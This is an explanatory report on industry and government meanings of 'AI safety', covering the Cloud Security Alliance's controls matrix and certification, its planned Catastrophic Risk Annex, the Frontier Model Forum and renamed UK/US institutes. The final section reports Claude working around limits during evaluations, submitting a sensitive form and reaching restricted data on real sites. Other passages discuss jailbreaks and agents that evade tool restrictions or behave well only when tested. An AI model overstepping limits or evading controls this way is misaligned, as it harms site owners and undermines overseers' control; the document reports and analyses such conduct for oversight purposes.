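# The Cloud Security Alliance's AI Safety Initiative and what "AI safety" means in industry

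## What the initiative is and what it first meant by "AI safety"

The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) is a not-for-profit industry body that sets security standards for cloud computing, the renting of computing power and software over the internet. Its members include cloud providers, software firms, AI companies and the businesses that buy from them. In December 2023 CSA launched its AI Safety Initiative with Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The initiative offers guidance, training and certification for organisations that build or use AI. Most of its output is advice to companies on adopting AI securely, governing its use and complying with the rules, so the name can mislead readers who know "AI safety" from debates about machines escaping human control. CSA started a project on catastrophic risk only in 2026.

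### A cloud-security body takes up AI

Jim Reavis, now chief executive of the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), launched it in 2009 at the RSA Conference, a large annual security industry event. A company that moves its records to a cloud provider usually cannot inspect the provider's data centre, so CSA developed other ways to establish trust. Its Cloud Controls Matrix catalogues safeguards for cloud services. Under its STAR programme (Security, Trust, Assurance and Risk), providers assess themselves or bring in outside auditors, and the results go into a public registry. Volunteer working groups do much of the research, which CSA publishes for free.

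Generative AI, which produces text, images or code on request, reached businesses much as the cloud did, as a service that anyone could try. The Cloud Security Alliance (2023) noted this similarity in July 2023, when it named the security executive Caleb Sima chair of its AI Safety Initiative, which had not yet formally launched. It also cited the popularity of its earlier 2023 paper on the security implications of ChatGPT. In Duo's *New Initiative Seeks to Bring Collaboration to AI Security*, Reavis similarly said that CSA had wanted to work on AI for several years and that the pairing of generative AI with cloud delivery supplied "the fuel". He hoped to have a framework of AI controls ready within a year, and he expected governments to regulate AI more heavily than the cloud.

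The formal launch followed on 12 December 2023, when the Cloud Security Alliance (2023) presented the five companies as partners. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the federal agency for civilian cyber defence, also took part, as did experts from other governments, universities and a range of industries. Four working groups had begun to meet, covering AI technology and risk, governance and compliance, controls, and organisational responsibilities. CSA counted more than 1,500 expert participants, the most for any initiative in its history. It did not report how many of them were writing anything, so the figure is better evidence of interest than of work done.

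Three of the five companies supplied quotations for the announcement, all from security leaders: Anthropic's chief security officer, Google Cloud's chief information security officer, and OpenAI's head of security. CSA quoted nobody from a team that studies how models behave. These were natural contacts for a security association, and they give some idea of which part of each company the initiative was dealing with.

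### From the initiative to the CSAI Foundation

The initiative remained a programme inside CSA for a little over two years. On 23 March 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) launched the CSAI Foundation, a separate body for its work on AI security and safety, and called it the "next evolution" of the initiative. By then the initiative had produced more than 30 white papers, a professional qualification, a certification scheme for organisations, and the AI Controls Matrix, a catalogue of safeguards for cloud-based AI.

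The CSAI Foundation is a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code, so it can accept tax-deductible donations and take grants for research and education. CSA describes it as an independent organisation working in the public interest. On its website, the foundation calls itself both independent and "an initiative of the Cloud Security Alliance" in the same sentence.

The programme changed more, moving from generative AI in 2023 to AI agents by 2026. The typical worry in 2023 was an employee pasting company secrets into a chatbot. Agents are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, for instance by operating software or handing work to other agents. CSA gave the foundation the mission of "Securing the Agentic Control Plane", meaning the software and procedures that identify each agent, set what it may do, and let people check its behaviour while it runs.

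Six programmes carried this mission at the start:

- monitoring agents in use for failures and new threats;
- guidance on deploying them securely;
- training and professional credentials;
- exchanges among executives;
- audits and certification;
- a forward-looking programme, which includes the Catastrophic Risk Annex, a planned extension of the AI Controls Matrix to large-scale harm.

In August 2026 the CSAI Foundation added a seventh, a centre for protecting and recovering data and systems in organisations that use agents.

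CSA also announced that its own role would change from defining good practice to running some of the systems involved. One example is a live environment in which agents interact and CSA collects data on what they do. Campus Technology's *Cloud Security Alliance Expands Focus on Governance and Assurance for Agentic AI* (2026) reported another: in April 2026, CSA gained authority to issue entries in the CVE system, the standard public list of known software flaws. In November 2026 the foundation's page still used the old name, offering the latest news "from the AI Safety Initiative" and listing a council that supports the initiative's mission.

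### Security, safety and alignment

Security specialists have long divided their work into confidentiality, integrity and availability. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Huang, 2024), a post on CSA's blog, applied these categories to AI. Ken Huang co-chaired two of the initiative's working groups at the time, so his post is the closest thing to an insider's definition from the initiative's early months.

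AI security is the protection of AI systems and their data against attack, theft, tampering and outage. For example, a hospital might use an AI system to read X-rays. Confidentiality fails if someone steals patient records from the system's training data. Integrity fails if an attacker adds false examples to that data, so that the system later misses tumours. Availability fails if someone floods the server with requests and the doctors cannot use the system.

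Now suppose the records stay private, nobody has tampered with the model, and it responds on time. It can still injure people, because the developer trained it mostly on scans from one group of patients and it makes more mistakes with everyone else. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) uses a similar medical system as an example of AI that is secure against data breaches but unsafe because of built-in bias. AI safety is the prevention of harm from AI systems, including harm that no attacker causes.

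Alignment, a narrower term within safety, means making an AI system pursue the goals and values that its developers or users intend. The X-ray reader has the right goal, a correct diagnosis, but lacks good data. A scheduling system that the hospital rewards for short waiting lists has the wrong goal, and may learn to meet it by turning complicated patients away. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) defines alignment as a system's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms, which may be those of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. Ken Huang considered alignment central to AI safety, but doubted that anyone could achieve it perfectly, given how little people agree on ethics.

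### Where researchers draw the line

Few people would dispute the X-ray cases, but deliberate misuse is harder to classify. Three recent attempts to draw the line put it in different places.

*AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the two fields by what they protect. Safety work protects the outside world from the system, and security work protects the system from hostile outsiders. The paper adds that the two fields reason differently. A safety engineer can often treat the world as fairly stable and try to minimise expected harm across the conditions the system will probably meet. A security engineer faces an opponent who studies every defence and looks for the input that defeats it, so the engineer must minimise the damage from the worst attack available, and do so again once the opponent adapts.

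Their best example is the jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to break its own rules. Qi and colleagues argued that a model's refusal to answer is itself a property of the system that deserves protection, so an attacker who breaks it has caused a security failure even if the resulting advice is poor. They were replying to critics who thought the danger was slight because the bomb-making advice from a jailbroken chatbot was naive and impractical. They also expected the danger to grow as models became more powerful. They argued that security is often a precondition of safety, since an attacker who subverts a system can turn it against the people around it.

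Lin and colleagues distinguish safety from security by intent, assigning accidents to safety and attacks to security. They use an example from communications to explain why the two need different tools. A sender can attach a checksum, a short number calculated from the message, and the receiver repeats the calculation to detect damage from a noisy line. Even a bigger or better checksum would not stop a forger, who can change the message and calculate a new checksum. The sender needs an authentication code, which depends on a secret key that the forger lacks. By the same reasoning, a model that its developer has tested thoroughly under ordinary conditions may still fail against the first determined attacker.

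Bengio and colleagues give the broadest definition of safety, in a report from a series that governments started at the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. They call a system safe if it is unlikely to cause harm, "whether through malicious misuse or system malfunctions". They define security as resilience to technical interference, such as a cyberattack or a leak of the model's source code.

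If a fraudster asks a chatbot for convincing scam letters and gets them without any hacking, Bengio and colleagues would count this as a safety problem. Qi and colleagues probably would too, because the victims are outside the system. Lin and colleagues list intentional misuse under security, and they also single out the 2025 edition of the international report for its broad use of "safety". Their rule is the tidiest of the three, but it classifies the same harm as safety or security depending on the user's intent. Asking what a safeguard protects is a more practical way to judge an organisation's claims, since an outsider can usually see whether it is there for the system or for the people the system affects.

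Qi and colleagues worried that academics might call for "AI safety" rules, meaning to include security without saying so, that policymakers would take the term in its narrower sense, and that the rules would then leave security out. CSA's usage carries the opposite risk, because a customer who reads "AI safety" on a document about access rights and data protection may assume that somebody has also examined how the model behaves.

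### How the initiative described its own scope

In its December 2023 launch announcement, the Cloud Security Alliance said it wanted to supply the tools, templates and know-how customers needed to deploy AI safely, ethically and within the rules. The announcement promised guidelines for both AI safety and AI security but defined neither term.

CSA's other early statements show the same concern with practical use. When the Cloud Security Alliance announced Sima's appointment in July, he said that in the cybersecurity industry "our priority is safety", and he spoke of fitting AI to the industry's existing safety principles. In the same announcement, Reavis looked forward to "the prescription for securing AI". The two men seem to have been describing the same work, which Sima called safety and Reavis called security. In an early statement of the initiative's mission, the Cloud Security Alliance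 promised free guidance that would give customers of all sizes the confidence to "accelerate responsible adoption" of AI. The initiative aimed at adoption from the outset and left it to others to decide whether a given model should exist.

In March 2024, three months after the launch, Huang wrote that the initiative's first deliverables would concentrate on AI security, and that covering both security and safety was its long-term objective. None of the four working groups had "security" or "safety" in its title, so the titles did not indicate which came first. Huang defined security broadly, including data privacy, access control, backups and spare computing capacity.

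Huang also understood safety broadly. For him it covered alignment, reliability, transparency, fairness and privacy, and his article discussed existential risk, military AI and the thought experiment of a machine that turns all available resources into paperclips. He observed that AI security had fairly settled terms and classifications, whereas AI safety lacked common definitions. This may be partly why security came first. The Cloud Security Alliance mainly produces checklists and certificates, which need terms that different auditors will interpret the same way, and in early 2024 only AI security had such terms.

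The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) also referred to more advanced AI from the start. Its launch announcement said it was building safeguards for existing generative AI in a form that would help prepare for "much more powerful AI systems", and Anthropic's security chief spoke of keeping an eye on more advanced AI "down the line". But none of the four working groups had future systems as its named subject, and CSA set no date for turning to them. Its first dedicated project, the Catastrophic Risk Annex, came more than two years after the launch.

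## How "AI safety" becomes controls, audits and certificates

The AI Controls Matrix (AICM), a spreadsheet of control objectives that CSA released in July 2025, is the basis for the initiative's questionnaires, audits and certificates for organisations. Each objective states a safeguard that an organisation must have in place and that an assessor can check, such as encrypting stored data. For a company seeking a certificate, "AI safety" in practice means whatever these objectives cover.

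### Inside the AI Controls Matrix

Version 1.0 had 243 objectives in 18 domains, or subject areas, such as access management, data privacy and supply chains. CSA's chief technology officer, Daniele Catteddu (2025), in *Introducing the CSA AI Controls Matrix*, listed five ways in which the spreadsheet classifies each objective:

- **Control type:** whether the safeguard is specific to AI, specific to the cloud, or relevant to both.
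- **Applicability and ownership:** which company in the supply chain is responsible for it.
- **Architectural relevance:** which part of the system it protects, from the building and the network up to the application and its data.
- **Lifecycle relevance:** the stage at which it applies, from preparation through development, evaluation, deployment and delivery to retirement.
- **Threat category:** what it guards against.

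The lifecycle stages match those the Cloud Security Alliance (2024) set out a year earlier for services built on large language models. In that document, the evaluation stage includes bias testing and red teaming, in which a team deliberately attacks the model.

The nine threat categories are the best guide to what CSA was worried about. Four concern the model and its data: tampering with the model, stealing it, poisoning its training data and leaking sensitive information. Three concern the service around the model: breakdowns, denial-of-service attacks, and apps or plug-ins with weak security. The last two are weaknesses in the supply chain and loss of governance or compliance. Most of the nine describe an attack or a weakness that an attacker could use.

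None of the nine categories explicitly includes a model that pursues the wrong goal. The hospital scheduling system that learns to turn complicated patients away has not been stolen or tampered with, and it runs without interruption. "Loss of governance" is the nearest fit, but the hospital would probably think of it only after somebody noticed the missing patients. The categories also don't explicitly include misuse that could kill large numbers of people. Someone can persuade a chatbot to help with a biological weapon without stealing the model, poisoning its data or crashing the service.

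Open Security Architecture's *CSA AI Controls Matrix v1.0.3* lists all 243 objectives, and none of their titles mentions misaligned goals or mass-casualty misuse. Several objectives could still help with these risks, including those on guardrails, sandboxing and security boundaries for agents. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026), the objective on output validation calls for filtering output against "unwanted behaviour" according to the organisation's policies and the law. A developer that forbids help with weapons could satisfy it with a filter for such requests. Under the AICM, the developer decides what else is unwanted.

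### How much of the matrix is new

CSA built the AICM on its Cloud Controls Matrix, which has 197 objectives in 17 domains according to Cyber Compliance Watch. The AICM has 46 more, which is about 19 percent of its 243 objectives. Thirteen of the 46 form the new Model Security domain, and the other 33 are in existing domains. Much of the rest of the AICM is familiar from any security audit, including objectives on cabling, clean desks and automatic lock screens.

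This is a net count and probably understates the change, because CSA may have reworded objectives it inherited. GRC-02 is titled "Risk Management Program", but the programme it describes is specifically for managing AI risk. The guidance can also add AI to an old subject, such as background checks, where CSA advises employers to verify a candidate's AI expertise.

Another comparison suggests that most of the AICM is conventional security. Open Security Architecture compared the AICM with SP 800-53, a general catalogue of security and privacy controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It estimated that the NIST controls cover, on average, 74.4 percent of what each AICM control requires, and it rated only two of the 243 AICM controls as weakly covered. The percentages rest on expert judgement, so the average is approximate.

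Even the Model Security domain is mainly about protecting the model. Its 13 objectives include securing the training pipeline, scanning model files, documenting models and resisting adversarial attacks. Sam Washko, who heads one of the AICM's task groups, said in a podcast quoted by ReversingLabs that the domain "covers a lot of attacks on machine-learning models". Two objectives, on continuous monitoring and model failure, could also catch harm that no attacker causes.

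Version 1.1, which CSA published in 2026, has 247 objectives, still in 18 domains, and a questionnaire of 320 questions (Bregkou, 2026, *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*). It follows a revised Cloud Controls Matrix, so subtracting that matrix's old total of 197 from 247 would not show how many objectives concern AI.

### One control from objective to registry

GRC-15, "Human supervision", is one of the objectives closest to the wider debate about AI safety. It requires an organisation to establish, carry out and assess measures "to ensure human oversight and control of the AI system", in line with regulation and its own risk management. It does not specify how much control is enough.

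CSA adds some detail in guidance for five roles: the model developer, the company that runs a platform for models, the application developer, the customer, and the cloud provider. For all five roles, its *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) recommend naming the people responsible for oversight, requiring human approval of high-impact decisions, and recording each time a reviewer overrides the system. They also suggest an appeals process. A model developer should also have people review its assumptions and data labels during training, and should set up a committee to approve models for regulated or high-impact uses. If a bank uses the model to score loan applicants, a person should approve any update that affects those scores.

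The company then fills in the AI-CAIQ, the questionnaire that goes with the AICM. For each control, the company describes what it does, what evidence it has, and where its responsibility ends and the customer's begins. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Understanding STAR for AI Level 2* (2025) allows a company to answer "YES" despite minor gaps if it documents them with a plan and a date for closing them. A company can therefore answer "YES" on human supervision before all of that supervision is in place.

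The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* sets out six steps for auditing a model developer against GRC-15. The auditor checks that the developer has defined and documented its measures, that they comply with regulation and good practice, and that they reflect the level of risk. The auditor also checks that the responsible people carry out the measures, and that the developer monitors them against effectiveness metrics and reviews them periodically. A careful auditor could ask for a demonstration at several points, but none of the steps calls for switching the system off or testing whether a reviewer notices a bad decision.

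*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) explains that auditors can check documentation, cybersecurity or accuracy with checklists and quality thresholds, but that these methods do not easily establish whether human oversight is effective. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) argue that writers on the subject often confuse oversight with control, and that this hampers the design and evaluation of supervised systems. They treat control as operational and exercised beforehand or in real time. GRC-15 puts both words in one phrase, so a company could produce good records of its reviews without showing that anyone can stop the system in time.

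### What Level 1 and Level 2 establish

STAR for AI is CSA's programme for publishing the results. The Cloud Security Alliance (2025) launched it in October 2025 with two levels.

At Level 1, the company assesses itself and publishes its completed AI-CAIQ in the STAR registry. A customer can read the answer on human supervision there, but no outside auditor has checked it. The company can also submit its answers to Valid-AI-ted, an AI tool that scores them and awards a badge if they pass. The Cloud Security Alliance (2025) said the badge shows that a self-assessment has met its benchmarks for "completeness, clarity, and governance maturity", which are qualities of the written answers. When CSA introduced the tool for its cloud questionnaire, SecurityBrief UK reported that companies received their scores privately and could use the feedback to revise their entries. Non-members could resubmit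 ten times, and according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Valid-AI-ted*, members had unlimited attempts.

Level 2 adds an outside auditor. It opened in November 2025, and Microsoft and Zendesk were the first to qualify. At that point it required a completed AI-CAIQ, a passing Valid-AI-ted score, and certification under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organisation. The auditor certified the management system, and software scored the company's account of its AICM controls, so a company could reach Level 2 without an outside auditor working through the six steps for GRC-15.

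CSA has since given companies more options and the auditor a larger role. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI*, a company can now build on ISO/IEC 42001, on ISO/IEC 27001 (the information security management standard), or on both. It can also use SOC 2, a type of audit report many software customers already know. CSA presents the AICM as extending the ISO certificates with more controls, which the company has implemented and an assessor has examined. Under the Cloud Security Alliance's *Submission Guide* (2026), issued in October, the auditor responsible for the certification must submit the Level 2 entry. An assessor's examination is better evidence than a scored questionnaire, though the auditor's instructions for GRC-15 still focus on the company's procedures.

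### Reading the map to the EU AI Act

CSA also compares the AICM with laws and other standards, so that a company can reuse work it has already done. For every AICM objective, the mapping records whether the other text has an equivalent (no gap), something similar (partial gap) or nothing comparable (full gap). Bregkou published these totals for version 1.1:

| Framework | No gap | Partial gap | Full gap |
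|---|---:|---:|---:|
| BSI AIC4, a German catalogue for AI cloud services | 210 | 34 | 3 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | 145 | 97 | 5 |
| AIUC-1, a certification standard for AI agents | 70 | 73 | 104 |
| EU AI Act | 50 | 112 | 85 |
| NIST's AI risk frameworks | 18 | 119 | 110 |

The 85 full gaps are AICM objectives that have no counterpart in the EU AI Act, not parts of the Act that the AICM fails to cover. Suppose a law imposed only one duty, human supervision, and GRC-15 met it completely. The mapping would show one objective with no gap and 246 with a full gap, even though a company that followed the AICM would comply with the entire law. If legislators then added a duty that the AICM does not mention, the figures would stay the same.

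To find out how much of the Act the AICM leaves uncovered, one would have to look for each of the Act's requirements in the AICM. Catteddu promised such "reverse mappings" in July 2025, but Bregkou did not list any among the contents of version 1.1.

The totals show that the AICM has the most in common with a German catalogue that also extends cloud security to AI, and the least with NIST's frameworks for thinking about AI risk. Bregkou considers the gaps with NIST and the Act expected, because those texts leave data-centre security, encryption and similar matters to others. That explains the full gaps well enough, but the many partial gaps are harder to interpret without reading each entry.

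### The certificate and the pledge

CSA worked with Northeastern University to develop the Trusted AI Safety Expert (TAISE) certificate for professionals. CSA's notes to *AI Controls Matrix v1* (2025) describe the course as helping them manage AI risks, apply safety controls and lead responsible adoption of AI. These are skills for introducing AI into a business, and the certificate does not assess any particular AI system. At the launch of the CSAI Foundation, CSA also announced TAISE-Agent, a certification for autonomous agents that is to include an evaluation of their behaviour.

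The AI Trustworthy Pledge is less demanding than STAR for AI. Signatories promise safe and compliant systems, which means prioritising users' safety and complying with the law, as well as transparency, ethical accountability and privacy. Early signatories included Okta, Deloitte Consulting and Zscaler. Each signatory receives a digital badge, and Catteddu recommended the pledge as a way to stand out in the market before formal certification arrived. He did not describe any audit of whether signatories keep their promises.

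### The Catastrophic Risk Annex

CSA plans to extend all this to the worst outcomes through the Catastrophic Risk Annex, a project of the CSAI Foundation. The Cloud Security Alliance's *CSAI Foundation Announces Key Milestones to Secure the Agentic Control Plane* (April 2026) gave the annex's scope as loss of human oversight, uncontrolled system behaviour, and other large-scale, irreversible consequences for society. Security Boulevard's *Frameworks Don't Build Trust. Adoption Does* (2026) described these as failures that the AICM does not yet fully address. CSA's summary does not mention the use of AI to build weapons, although one of the planned tests, resistance to jailbreaks, is relevant to that risk.

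The annex will identify which AICM objectives already matter for catastrophic risk, add new ones where there are gaps, and specify the evidence an assessor needs. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder with a long-standing interest in AI safety, is paying for the work as its "founding benefactor". The Cloud Security Alliance announced in August 2026 that Coefficient Giving is also a Vanguard member of the foundation, alongside the security companies Qualys, Rubrik and Zscaler.

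As the Cloud Security Alliance explained in *The Catastrophic Risk Annex* (2026), the project had four phases:

1. **June to September 2026:** turn catastrophic scenarios into control objectives, in groups such as limits on autonomy, rules for the use of tools, and containment. Evidence would include logs from running systems, red-team results and incident drills.
2. **October to December 2026:** write test procedures, for example to find out whether an agent can get around restrictions on its tools.
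3. **January to June 2027:** try out the assessments with AI labs, cloud providers and other businesses, and train assessors.
4. **July to December 2027:** publish entries in the STAR for AI registry and a report on the state of catastrophic-risk controls.

CSA's later accounts are less exact. On 5 August 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) announced the launch of the project, now in three phases: developing the controls, convening experts to review and stress-test them, and running pilot audits. It said the expert group "will convene", but the CSAI Foundation's *Catastrophic Risk Annex*, the project's own page, described the group as "convened and at work". The group is meant to bring together specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity and national security. Its two co-leads, Catteddu and John Yeoh, are CSA executives. The pilot audits are still planned for 2027 and the finished annex for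 December of that year, so the annex is still a work plan and no company can yet be certified against it.

### Can an audit reach a model's goals?

The Cloud Security Alliance begins its case for the annex by arguing that many current controls are too abstract to validate, too static to capture what a running system does, and too narrow for failures that spread across systems. The first two criticisms apply fairly well to its own GRC-15. CSA wants safeguards that an independent assessor can test, so that developers, customers and regulators can compare results instead of relying on statements of principle. When the project launched in August, Jim Reavis called for frameworks that organisations could implement, "not just theoretical discussions about risk".

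Its proposed tests are much more demanding than the six steps for human supervision. For example, an agent that operates software for an electricity company might need a person's approval before it cuts power to a district. An assessor could try to make it act without approval, order a shutdown in the middle of a task, and check whether engineers can reverse its last actions. The assessor could also check whether the monitoring system raises an alarm when the agent does something unexpected. If the shutdown fails, the company has found an important problem without having to determine what the agent is trying to do.

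An assessor can establish that an agent lacks the password to a control room without knowing the agent's goals. This is an advantage because containment is most valuable when those goals are in doubt. But the result holds only for the conditions and attacks the assessor tried. An agent with new tools or a more capable underlying model may find a route that the test did not include, so a certificate can go out of date even if the company's procedures stay the same.

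A successful test also reveals little about why the agent behaved well. An agent might stop on command because training gave it the aims its operators intended, because it has different aims but no means of resisting, or because it recognises that it is being tested. Logs and red-team exercises might expose some bad behaviour, but an agent with a clean record could still have a goal that would cause harm in a situation nobody has tried.

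How much this matters depends on whether the safeguards would hold against a system trying to defeat them. A well-designed audit could justify considerable confidence when an agent has narrow permissions and an off switch it cannot reach. For a frontier model, one at or near the current limit of capability, the assessor would also need evidence about what the model can do and how it behaves when it has a chance to evade control. CSA has said it intends the annex for pilot audits of frontier models, which would require developers to give assessors far more access than a questionnaire does.

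## How the Frontier Model Forum and government AI institutes use the term

All five companies that joined CSA's launch also belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body focused on the risks of frontier models. Government institutes in Britain and the United States test such models. Both institutes had "safety" in their names until their governments removed the word in 2025.

### The Frontier Model Forum

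Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, five months before CSA launched its initiative. In the joint announcement (Google's *Frontier Model Forum*), they promised technical evaluations and a public library of solutions for the wider industry. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, when the Forum described itself as the only industry-supported body dedicated to the safety of frontier models. The same six companies were members two years later.

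Very few other organizations can join the Frontier Model Forum. According to the Forum's *Membership*, an applicant must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale, and that its safety reviews can delay or suspend a release. It must also commit to funding the Forum's work for at least three years. A bank or hospital that buys AI can join CSA but would be unlikely to qualify for the Forum.

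The Frontier Model Forum is a 501(c)(6), the US tax status for business associations, according to its *Our mission*. Members' fees fund it, their representatives sit on its board, and it does not lobby. Its *Annual Report* (2025) lists operating revenue of $3 million in the 2025 financial year, up from $2 million the year before. Most of the six board members work in policy or public affairs, whereas the company representatives CSA quoted at the launch of its AI Safety Initiative were all heads of security. The two bodies seem to deal with different departments of the same companies.

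The Forum concentrates on threats to public safety, especially chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and advanced cyberattacks. Its four workstreams are biology, cyber risk, AI security, and the frameworks developers use to manage severe risks. The AI security workstream, which covers protecting models and the environments where companies train and run them, is closest to CSA's main business.

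Much of the Frontier Model Forum's output is technical guidance. A May 2025 brief covers biosafety thresholds, the points at which a model's biological knowledge requires further assessment or stronger safeguards. Another brief proposes which results of biological safety tests companies should publish, which they should share only with trusted experts, and which they should keep private. The Forum's *Publications* for 2026 include briefs on the security of AI agents and on whether people can monitor a model through its written reasoning.

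The Frontier Model Forum's newest product is a severity scale for jailbreaks that unlock help with cyberattacks. *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* has assessors score each jailbreak on how much capability it gives an attacker, how wide a range of tasks it covers, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. A jailbreak that yields a textbook explanation of a known attack should therefore rank below one that gets a model to break into a company's network. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, compared the scale to CVSS, the scoring system security teams use for software flaws. The Forum still has to find out whether different assessors reach similar scores, and it is taking public comments until 21 December 2026.

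The Forum also supports research through the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million programme that its founding members set up with several philanthropic donors. The fund gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 in its second, in November 2025. One grant paid for the Virology Capabilities Test, 322 questions that measure how well a model can help somebody solve practical problems in a virus laboratory. A review of company procedures would not reveal this ability.

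In March 2025, the Forum's members signed an agreement that lets them exchange information about flaws in frontier models, threats to those models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, including the ability to act autonomously. Recipients may use the information only for purposes related to safety and security. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026, members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks and better safety protocols, and the Forum planned to try the arrangement with other frontier developers. Because the exchange is confidential, outsiders cannot verify the Forum's claim that it has made models safer.

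### Two governments drop "safety"

The British government launched its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at the first AI safety summit. According to eWeek, its original aim was to "explore all the risks" of AI, including social harms. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute. In a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name better reflected its focus on serious risks with security implications. He listed chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

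The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* stated that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It also announced a team on criminal misuse and closer ties with the defence and national security agencies. Yet Kyle said in the same press release that the institute's work "won't change", and the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. If Hogarth was right, the institute's work was narrower than its old name implied.

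The British meaning of "security" still includes some of what researchers call safety. In a ministerial statement published ten days after the renaming, the government warned that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them (Parallel Parliament, 2025). *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., December 2026) reported from the institute's pre-deployment tests that frontier models were becoming harder to monitor.

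The institute's other recent work better fits its new name, the AI Security Institute. It found that leading open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. The institute has also studied how AI persuades people and extended its research partnership with Google DeepMind. In October, the journalist Ros Taylor (2026) wrote in *The UK's AI Security Institute* that the institute was in a delicate position as calls for regulation grew. Muncaster (2026) reported in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* that the government announced plans that month to adjust legislation and improve the response to AI incidents.

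The United States went further in changing the stated purpose. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) described the original office, created under the Biden administration, as working to define AI's risks and offer guidance on reducing them. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations" had been imposed in the name of national security and said such standards would no longer limit innovators.

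CAISI, which remains part of NIST, is industry's main point of contact in the government for testing commercial AI. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It also examines foreign AI systems for hidden weaknesses and malign influence and, on behalf of the United States, opposes foreign regulation it considers burdensome.

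Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Carvao (2025) saw a move away from long-term risk and public accountability, towards speed and global competitiveness. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, published a more favourable response from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, which welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Lutnick's statement supports both readings. The renamed institute kept its tests for weapons and cyber risks, but it now also has a duty to promote American technology.

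In early 2026 CAISI asked for information on the security of AI agents, and the Forum replied in March. *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) reports that by June OpenAI, Google and other developers were submitting their latest models for a voluntary White House review, which Meta had not yet joined. In August, *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that the White House had since announced a framework for evaluating frontier models but decided not to publish it. Outsiders therefore cannot compare the framework's tests with those of the British institute or with CSA's controls.

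The institutes' international network also dropped "safety" from its name. Governments formed it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and since December 2025 it has been called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

### Two meanings of "security"

CSA and the two governments mean different things by "AI security." CSA mostly uses the term to mean protecting a company's own data and systems. The governments use it to mean protecting their countries and people from those who would use AI as a weapon or to commit crimes.

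A chatbot that gives someone workable instructions for making a nerve agent may have passed every company security check, but an institute that tests for chemical weapons risks would treat the answer as a grave failure. The theft of patient records from a hospital's AI system would be a serious security problem for the hospital, but CAISI would learn little from it about the dangers of frontier models.

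The meanings overlap when an attacker steals a powerful model, because the developer loses valuable property and the thief may gain a weapon. They also overlap when a company buys a foreign model with a hidden backdoor. In most other cases, a buyer needs to know which kind of security a supplier means.

| | CSA's initiative | Frontier Model Forum | UK and US institutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Whose conduct is at issue** | Companies that build, host or use AI | Developers of frontier models, mainly its six members | Developers of advanced AI, including foreign ones |
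| **Which harms count** | Mainly attacks, leaks, outages and compliance failures | Large-scale harm, especially from weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous models | Threats to national security; in the UK, also crime and models that escape oversight |
| **Evidence** | Questionnaires, audits and certificates | Technical guidance, severity ratings and shared warnings | Tests of models, and research |
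| **Who sees it** | Anyone can read registry entries; auditors see more | Anyone can read the guidance; only participants see the warnings | Developers and governments; the public sees selected results |
| **After a bad result** | The company may miss out on a badge or certificate | Each developer decides what to fix | The developer and the government decide how to respond |

### Claude on real websites

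Anthropic's incident report *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) shows how the three approaches fit together. In it, Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites and systems. For example, Claude had submitted a sensitive form when it should not have and reached data that a website had restricted. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic notified the agencies, briefed the White House, and judged the real-world impact minimal.

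A summary on the Korean developers' forum PyTorchKR, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), adds that most of the cases involved what Anthropic calls persistence. Claude worked around limits that kept it from finishing a task, instead of stopping. Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could check its security and monitoring.

No attacker caused these events, so they were safety failures. But an agency that received an unwanted form could easily see the same event as a security incident.

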